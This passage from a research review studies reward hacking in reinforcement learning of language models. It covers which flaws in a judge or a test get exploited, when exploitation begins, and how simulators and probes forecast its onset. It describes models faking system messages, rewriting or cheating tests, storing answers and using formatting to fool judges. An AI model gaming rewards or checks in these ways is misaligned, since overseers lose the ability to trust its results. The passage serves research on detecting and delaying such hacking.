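| | Appeal to theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | Never |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math, 1.5 billion | Appeal to theorems | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
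| | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | Never |

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone would have been wrong in four and propensity alone in two. However, Lyu and colleagues trained a policy only if its top exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest, and they dropped one planned pair because the ranking was too uncertain. The six runs therefore show that exposure can predict the first pattern when the top exposure is clearly highest, but they don't show how well it predicts when the top two are close.

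### When exploitation begins

If a pattern takes hold after earning a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling its exposure should halve the time this takes. The main runs fit this well. For exposure x, exploitation began at about

step = 281 / x^1.03

For the claim about algorithms, which has an exposure of 3.3, the formula predicts onset at step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153. The onset came at step 60. In all nine later runs where the exposure-based prediction of the pattern was right, the onset fell inside the window. But the windows are wide, and in all six runs with two planted patterns, the onset came early, at 62–73% of the predicted step. The number of rewards that the winning patterns earned before onset also varied, from 234 to 804 in the main runs.

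In the main runs, training never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. That figure is not a safe limit, because it partly reflects how long the runs lasted. A pattern with an exposure of 0.5 would take hold at about step 570 according to the formula, but these runs stopped at step 300. Onset also depends on the rest of the training recipe, which *SimHack* models as a whole.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

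Hard problems were those the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy problems were those it solved five to seven times. On easy problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

Part of the explanation is how the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), turns rewards into updates. It draws eight responses to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces a response. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted response has an advantage of

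√( 7·(1 − q) / (8·q) )

An exploit has an advantage of 2.5 if it is the only response the judge accepts in a group of eight, but 0.5 if the judge accepts six of the eight. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of responses to hard problems and 61–67% of responses to easy ones, so a successful exploit counted for about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems.

Failed exploits matter too, because the algorithm makes rejected responses less likely. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. If q₀ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts, the expected effect of a pattern is proportional to

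propensity × ( false-positive rate − q₀ ) / √( q₀·(1 − q₀) )

A claim that the judge accepts 61% of the time does much better than average on hard problems, where q₀ is about 21%. On easy problems, where q₀ is nearer 64%, the same claim would slowly become rarer. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time would still become more common there, so training on easy problems may only delay such a flaw.

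In a secondary analysis, Lyu and colleagues found that this score had an AUC of 0.993 and identified the first pattern in all 12 main runs and all six runs with two planted patterns. The score also helps to explain why the prediction about the fake system message failed. The judge accepted that message 30% of the time and the policy's ordinary responses 26% of the time, so the message had almost no advantage. However, the score ranked the winning pattern in that run second.

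The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two collections, which weakens the comparison between them. The judges' acceptance rates differed just as clearly within one collection, but the researchers did not train on one collection alone. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives some independent support from coding tasks, where a policy that could not get enough reward by solving problems began rewriting the tests.

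### Why another flaw can take over later

The finished model may have a different flaw from the one that spread first. In four runs, the less exposed pattern had the higher false-positive rate, and by step 300 it had replaced the first pattern to spread in three of them. The replacement's exposure before training was only between 0.9 and 1.5.

The average reward changes as the first flaw spreads. In the second pair in the table, the judge accepts "{" 69% of the time. Once nearly every response is "{", the average acceptance rate is also about 69%, so "{" no longer has an advantage. "Thought process:" still has one, because the judge accepts it 86% of the time. It can replace "{" if the policy keeps producing it, as happened here. In the run where the appeal to theorems had disappeared from the outputs, its higher false-positive rate made no difference.

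Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows the same sequence in a policy with three possible actions. Training reinforces each action in proportion to its probability multiplied by its advantage. In one example, honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and a hack always earns 1. If the hack starts out rare, the policy first learns to make honest attempts. As the average reward approaches 0.8, honest attempts stop gaining probability. With enough further training the policy switches to the hack, and a developer who stopped checking after the honest phase would miss the change.

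Geodesic also proves that if two actions tie for the highest reward, the more common one keeps increasing its lead. Under the ideal exponential tilt, their relative odds would not change. The starting policy's habits can therefore matter more in a real run than the tilt formula implies. But when the simulation updates the policy from small samples, chance in the first few steps can lead the same starting policy to different outcomes.

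### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

The experiment shows that exposure can predict which planted flaw a small model will exploit, but its relevance to natural flaws is less certain. As expected, exploitation increased with the dose, from none of the patterns at 0.3% to two of 112 cases at 1.2% and seven of 112 at 4.0%. However, the main statistical test fell just short of significance (p = 0.056).

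Planting also made propensity easy to measure. If Lyu and colleagues had used the planted doses instead of the measured propensities, they would still have identified all 12 winners, with an AUC of 0.971. An evaluator of an ordinary model has no planted doses to use and must measure much rarer behaviour.

In the control runs, even a judge that accepted every worthless answer would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 of them per step, so it is unsurprising that nothing happened in 300 steps. These runs therefore do not test whether exposure can rank natural flaws. Huang and colleagues did see natural flaws take over, in a run with 32 times as many rollouts per step. But 32 times as many rollouts may not mean 32 times the exposure, because a larger batch contains more examples of a rare pattern but each counts for less when the algorithm averages over the batch. Lyu and colleagues never varied the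 batch size, so their timing formula may not apply to other set-ups.

### Flaws that come with good answers

All 14 planted patterns replace the answer, whereas flattery, length or formatting can accompany a good answer. When they do, the reward for the answer's quality also reinforces the habit.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases by adding a bonus for features such as particular words or self-praise. Hacking began between step 68 and step 478 in six of their eight settings. Using the first 60 steps of training, they calculated each feature's odds of appearing in successful answers divided by its odds of appearing in unsuccessful ones. This ratio was between 0.9 and 1.1 in the three settings where hacking began by step 116, and between 0.5 and 0.6 in the two where it began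 after step 450. The policy therefore took longer to exploit features that were less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Wang and colleagues think hacking did not occur in the other two settings because the features were too rare there, which is consistent with propensity playing a role.

A bad habit can spread even when the reward makes no mistakes. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint about the answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's choice was correct. When at least half of the hints were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. In training, a wrong answer that followed a hint earned no reward, so the exposure of this behaviour was zero. It grew because following hints often led to correct answers. An evaluator therefore has to look at everything the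 reward reinforces alongside a habit, as well as the judge's false positives.

### Flaws nobody has listed

The 14 patterns come from lists that Huang et al. and Zhao et al. compiled after training runs had gone wrong. Exposure can rank the flaws on such a list, but it gives no score to flaws missing from the list.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a flaw that nobody had planted or listed. In one of 16 runs, the share of answers that a GPT-4o judge accepted rose suddenly at about step 400. In a later sample, the judge accepted 31.3% of the model's answers to a set of factual questions, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The model had learned to use headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context:". When Su had GPT-4o add similar formatting to answers from models that had not learned to do this, the judge accepted 7 to 13 percentage points more of them.

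This flaw was not especially rare, since in the other runs up to 22% of answers to one set of questions had such headings. An evaluator could have found the bias before training by comparing formatted and plain versions of the same answers, but only if they had thought to test formatting. Even then, they could not have been sure that a model would exploit the bias, because three other models trained on the same questions with the same judge did not.

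To look for unlisted flaws, an evaluator can sample the policy's responses to the training prompts, run the judge on all of them, and check the accepted ones against the gold reward. The share of all sampled responses that are accepted but wrong is the combined exposure per rollout of every flaw in the sample. Grouping the wrongly accepted responses by shared features can reveal new patterns. Some of these responses will be scattered mistakes with no common feature for training to reinforce, so a high share does not mean that hacking will follow.

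The size of the sample limits what this check can rule out. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 responses, its propensity is probably below 0.075%. With 256 rollouts per step, its exposure is at most 0.19, and by the timing formula it would not take hold until after step 1,500. With the 8,192 rollouts per step that Huang and colleagues used, its exposure could be as high as six rewarded responses per step. Lowering that limit to 0.19 would take a sample of about 128,000 responses.

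The sample also has to come from the policy and exploration method that the training run will use. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from AI systems, describes an agent that learned to play the computer game NetHack with a new kind of reward. The agent earned credit for reaching a character called the Oracle when it was only hallucinating one nearby. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this exploit, so a low propensity to use it under one of them would not have predicted what the new method found.

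## When will reward hacking take over a training run?

Exposure predicted well which flaw a policy would exploit first, but predicted the timing less precisely. A developer who knew more precisely when reward hacking would begin could end the run before then, or change the training recipe to delay it.

### Rare words that spread

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested how much a hack's starting rate matters, using hacks simple enough to count. The company trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on writing tasks and added a hidden bonus for using one particular word:

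reward = (1 − w) · task score + w · (1 if the word appears, 0 if not)

The prompt never mentioned the bonus. In one set of runs, the prompt was to write a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. The runs lasted 100 steps, with 128 responses per step.

| Rewarded word | Share of responses with the word before training | Steps until half the responses had it |
|---|---|---|
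| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

By step 100, "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of responses, and the share was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks spread slowly, but that no starting rate is low enough to be safe.

The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Its rarest word appeared about once in 640 responses, much more often than the natural flaws that Lyu and colleagues counted (about one in 9,200). A word with a starting rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear about once in a run of 12,800 responses. The low rates are also imprecise. All six rates match whole-number counts out of 640, and if that was the sample size, the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single response. The true rate could then be anywhere from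 0.004% to 0.9%.

Above 1%, each doubling of the starting rate saved about three to five steps. Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flatter below 1%, but the table doesn't clearly show this. "Copper" and "ocean" took almost the same number of steps, while "Tuesday" started at half the rate of "copper" and took more than 55 steps longer.

### Errors that barely matter, for a while

Shang and colleagues proved a theorem that seems to contradict Prime Intellect's conclusion. Suppose the proxy and gold rewards differ only on a set of outputs with total starting probability p. Train one policy on each reward. The total variation distance between the two policies stays below ε until training time T, provided that

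p ≤ 2ε / ( Δ · exp(10·B²·T) )

Here Δ is the largest error in the reward, and B is the length of the longest vector that represents an output in the simplified policy. For small steps, training time is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

The theorem assumes exact updates, which include every output, so it doesn't rely on rare outputs going unsampled. Rare outputs still have little effect because each output's contribution to the update is multiplied by its probability.

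However, the guarantee covers a fixed training time, and it requires the flaw's starting probability to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as that time grows. With B and Δ equal to 1 and a permitted difference of 1%, the threshold is about 1 in 7,400 at T = 0.5, 1 in 1.1 million at T = 1, and 1 in 24 billion at T = 2. Any flaw with a starting probability above zero will therefore exceed the threshold if the training time is long enough, and the guarantee will no longer apply.

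A case with two outputs shows what can happen then. Let the flawed output earn 1 and the ordinary one 0, and let the two share no features. In Shang and colleagues' model, the log-odds of the flawed output rise at the rate 2p(1 − p), where p is now its current probability. While the flaw is rare, this means that

time until the flaw makes up half of all outputs ≈ 1 / (2 · starting probability)

A flaw that starts at 1 in 10,000 takes about 5,000 units of time to take over. It grows to only 1 in 2,000 in the first 4,000 units, and the rest of the growth happens in the last 1,000. The theorem's bound is therefore far stricter than necessary here. A developer who compared the two policies early on would find almost no difference, as the theorem guarantees, even though one of them would later mostly hack, as Prime Intellect warns.

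Neither result gives a developer a safe number of training steps. Shang and colleagues analyse a single prompt with exact updates, and nobody has measured B or T for a language model in a way that would let a developer calculate a limit from the theorem. Real updates are also estimated from samples, so chance in the first few steps can make a hack happen sooner, as it does in Geodesic's toy model.

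### Competition from the real task

How soon a hack takes over also depends on what other ways the policy has to gain reward. In a second set of runs, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" in short texts that had to meet a list of requirements, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. The company kept the prompts the same but varied how meeting the requirements counted towards the task score.

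| Rule for the task score | Task score during training | Steps until half the responses had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every requirement must be met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one requirement is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

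The hack spread fastest when the task score couldn't improve, either because the task was too hard for the model or because the score was already perfect. If all the responses to a prompt have the same task score, the hidden bonus alone determines which ones the algorithm reinforces.

This also explains why the hack became more successful when Prime Intellect added a requirement that no word contain the letter "v", even though "silver" breaks it. So many ordinary words contain a "v" that the requirement kept the task score low for every response, which left the bonus as the easiest thing to improve.

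Lyu and colleagues found that planted flaws never took over on easy problems, whereas Prime Intellect's hack spread quickly on easy tasks, probably because the rewards differ. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a worthless answer that fools the judge earns the same reward as a correct one, so it has little advantage when many answers are correct. In Prime Intellect's, a response containing "silver" earns a bonus on top of a perfect task score, so it beats every response without the word.

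### Why a higher starting rate can mean a later onset

In *SimHack*, researchers at Google and the University of Illinois ran a much larger experiment on timing. They trained Qwen models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, and recorded every step of 325 runs with 33 recipes. The runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours and produced more than 19.3 million rollouts.

The training environments had two loopholes. In the first, the prompt named run_tests as the function that would check the solution but didn't show its code, so a model could write its own version that accepted anything. In the second, a model received reward for passing the examples in the prompt, so it could store those answers instead of solving the problem. Automatic rules labelled each rollout as correct, a hack or other. The researchers defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts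 were hacks.

They cite Prime Intellect's finding that the starting rate of hacking is informative, but report a counterexample in which one policy started with a higher rate than another and took substantially longer to reach onset. The main test also included recipes that all began from the same 4-billion-parameter model. Their starting rates were identical, so the starting rate couldn't explain why some reached onset earlier than others.

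Several parts of the recipe affected when reward hacking began. It began earlier with more rollouts per prompt, probably because a rare hack turns up sooner in a larger sample. It also began earlier when easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems then come together late in training, when hacks compete with few correct solutions.

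The overall rate also combines hacks that spread during training with failures that don't spread. In the second environment, programs that passed the examples because of an ordinary mistake were fairly common. Programs with stored answers were much rarer, but training amplified them.

### A simulator trained on small runs

The researchers built a simulator, also called SimHack, that forecasts onset for a recipe nobody has run. It doesn't contain a language model. It represents the policy by three probabilities for each training prompt, and repeats two operations:

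1. Choose the prompts that the recipe schedules for this step. For each one, draw as many outcomes as the recipe has rollouts, using that prompt's current probabilities of a correct answer, a hack or anything else.
2. Give each outcome its reward and calculate its advantage over the prompt's other outcomes, as GRPO does. Use the advantages to update the probabilities for every prompt, including those not in the batch.

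The starting probabilities come from sampling the model before training. For each prompt, the simulator stores the log-odds of a correct answer and of a hack, both relative to "other", and training adds an offset Δ to each. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time, hacks it 1% and fails in other ways 69%. Adding an offset of 2 to the hack alone raises hacking to 7%, and an offset of 4 raises it to 36%.

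The offsets change by an amount proportional to

A · Δ + b

The term with A strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and b adds new ones. Both depend on the outcomes in the batch and on vectors that the simulator learns for each prompt. These vectors describe how much a successful hack on one problem increases hacking on another. (The full version also smooths the updates over time and follows the recipe's learning-rate schedule.)

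The researchers fitted these vectors to the step-by-step records of real runs. They then simulated each new recipe 100 times, because onset varies by chance between runs of the same recipe.

The vectors also show which problems help hacking spread. A sample solution to the problem with the strongest effect on others returned stored answers for three inputs and zero for everything else. A developer could inspect or remove such problems before training.

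### How close the forecasts came

In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then used it to forecast runs of the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, which differed in prompt order, learning rate or number of rollouts. For each recipe, they used five of ten real runs as a rival forecast and the other five as the truth, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

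| Target recipe | Simulator's error in median onset | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, first seed | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second seed | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most hackable problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most hackable problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
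| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85 between forecast and real onset, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

A simulation of one model could beat real runs of another because the 23.5% measures how much two groups of five runs from the same recipe disagree. A forecast at the middle of all ten runs would miss by roughly half as much, so the simulator's forecasts were about as close to the middle as this test can detect. The zeros in the last row probably mean that no run reached onset, since the researchers recorded the final step as the onset for such runs. Without the recipe in that row, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

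The simulator's advantage nearly disappears for early onsets. A cautious developer would want to know the step by which a fifth of runs have started hacking. The researchers scored forecasts of this step with a loss that penalises a late forecast four times as heavily as an early one. The average loss was 0.079 for the simulator and 0.083 for five real runs.

The published comparison also omits a simpler method, which is to run each recipe on the small model and use the onset found there as the prediction. The dataset contains 195 runs of the small model in 20 settings, so it seems possible to test this method for at least some recipes.

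The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at 49 hours each. But that figure doesn't include measuring the starting probabilities. For that, the researchers drew about a million rollouts (1,024 for each of 992 problems), 17 times as many as an average training run in the dataset. Sampling needs less compute than training, and one set of measurements serves every recipe that begins from the same model. The method is therefore worthwhile when a developer has many recipes to compare.

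### Pushing the onset back

The researchers designed several prompt orders by hand and used the simulator to choose the four most promising. They then trained real models with these and with four standard orders (random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last). Reward hacking began 96.6% later on average with the chosen orders, and the models solved 4.7% more problems without hacking before it began.

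This forecast came before the training, so it is stronger evidence than a good fit to finished runs. Simulated and real onset had a correlation of 0.79 across all eight orders. The baseline is an average that includes the easiest-first order, which tends to lead to early hacking, so the gain over a random order alone may be different. Delaying onset helps only if the run ends before hacking starts, because the loophole remains.

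In these experiments, medians of five runs can differ by 20% or more, so Prime Intellect's smaller differences call for caution. A gap between 47 and 51 steps in what appear to be single runs means little. One of Prime Intellect's more surprising results is uncertain for the same reason. When the prompt told the one-billion-parameter model not to write about metals, "silver" took over at step 41 instead of step 64. A three-billion-parameter model showed a smaller gap in the same direction (step 53 instead of step 66), so the effect may be real, but repeated runs are needed to confirm it.

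### Warning signs during a run

A developer can also look for signs of hacking during training. EleutherAI tested one candidate sign, the trend in a rare behaviour's estimated probability, in supervised fine-tuning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME) instead questions the model about programs that pass flawed tests without solving the task.

The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming contests, with tests that it could cheat in three ways, such as by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded the answers. The PRIME score is the share of cheating programs for which the model did well on all three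 questions.

| Event | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judging whether programs are correct passes its threshold | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept passes its threshold | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the tests passes its threshold | 103 |
| PRIME score reaches 0.35 | 124 |
| Hacking reaches 25% and stays there | 164 |

The PRIME score therefore gave about 40 steps of warning, and it predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate alone. The first event is weak evidence of danger, since any model that improves at programming should also improve at judging programs. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so the 40-step lead was measured on these runs but has not been tested as an alarm. A developer with a complete set of tests would have had another sign, because the share of programs that passed them peaked near step 100 and then fell.

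Changing the reward partway through training shows more clearly what the score measures. At about step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training some copies on the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score thus reflects whether the model can exploit the tests and can stay high even when the reward gives it no reason to, so an alarm based on the score alone would have gone off throughout training on the complete tests.

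After two of the three cheats were blocked, the model switched to the third, which appeared in 49–61% of outputs within 60 training steps. The model's ability to explain that cheat rose 12 to 17 steps before its use did. This gives little warning, and the questions that test this ability require examples of each cheat in advance.

Prime Intellect proposes a sign that needs no questions, the spread of the hidden bonus among responses to the same prompt. The spread peaked within two steps of when "silver" appeared in half the responses. Any bonus that is either 0 or 1 has its largest spread at that point, because its variance is h(1 − h), where h is the share of responses that earn it. A peak therefore confirms that the hack has taken over, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

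### Models of which traits spread

Some researchers want a general theory of how training changes behaviour, including behaviour that no reward targets. Prime Intellect saw several such changes. When it rewarded the word "Tuesday", the word "iron" became more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, because the model had started to write a different kind of story.

The rule that Soubki and colleagues derived for the share of outputs with a pattern has a more general form, which also covers traits that come in degrees. Let s be the amount of a trait in an output, and let ω again be the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. If an output's trait score doesn't depend on the model that produced it,

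change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

A trait grows if it is more common in the outputs that the update favours, whatever the reason. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt, traits became more common if they were correlated with high-quality actions and less common if they were correlated with low-quality ones, although the traits were not part of the reward. A formula for this effect also closely tracked the growth of hint-following in an arithmetic experiment.

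Because ω is known only after each update, a developer forecasting onset would need a separate model of ω for every future step. SimHack's learned vectors do a similar job for three categories of behaviour.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a toy model to study when training produces reward-seeking, the habit of reasoning about how to get reward and acting on it. In the toy model, each rollout uses either this reasoning or task-specific skills. Reward-seeking can take over if it earns more at the start, or if the model gets better at it faster. If it also transfers between tasks better than the task-specific skills do, it grows faster when training includes more kinds of task. It can then take over even if it is rarer at the start, but the rarer it is, the more varied the training set must be. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between takeover and no takeover is almost a straight line.

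The post warns against taking the model's details seriously. The model assumes, for example, that learning specific skills does not improve reward-seeking, and the post proposes experiments on small language models to test it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Such measurements would let researchers compare and test arguments about training that are now mostly qualitative. The researchers report checking it in several reinforcement-learning set-ups. The framework is meant to find which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause, rather than to forecast the step at which a hack takes over.

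### Small runs first

Combining small real runs with a simulator is currently the best-tested way to predict when reward hacking will take over. Researchers have used it to forecast the onset of hacking in a larger model to within about 11%, and to choose better prompt orders before training on them.

These forecasts work only for hacks that a detector already recognises. SimHack has one category for hacks, and it would count a new exploit that the detector missed as a correct answer or as "other". The simulator also learns a separate set of vectors for each prompt, so a developer who changes the pool of prompts has to collect new runs. The small model also has to find the hack itself. The larger model in these experiments was still small by current standards, and it used the same loopholes as the smaller model from the same family. If a more capable model can carry out an exploit that the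 small one never manages, the small runs provide no data for predicting it.
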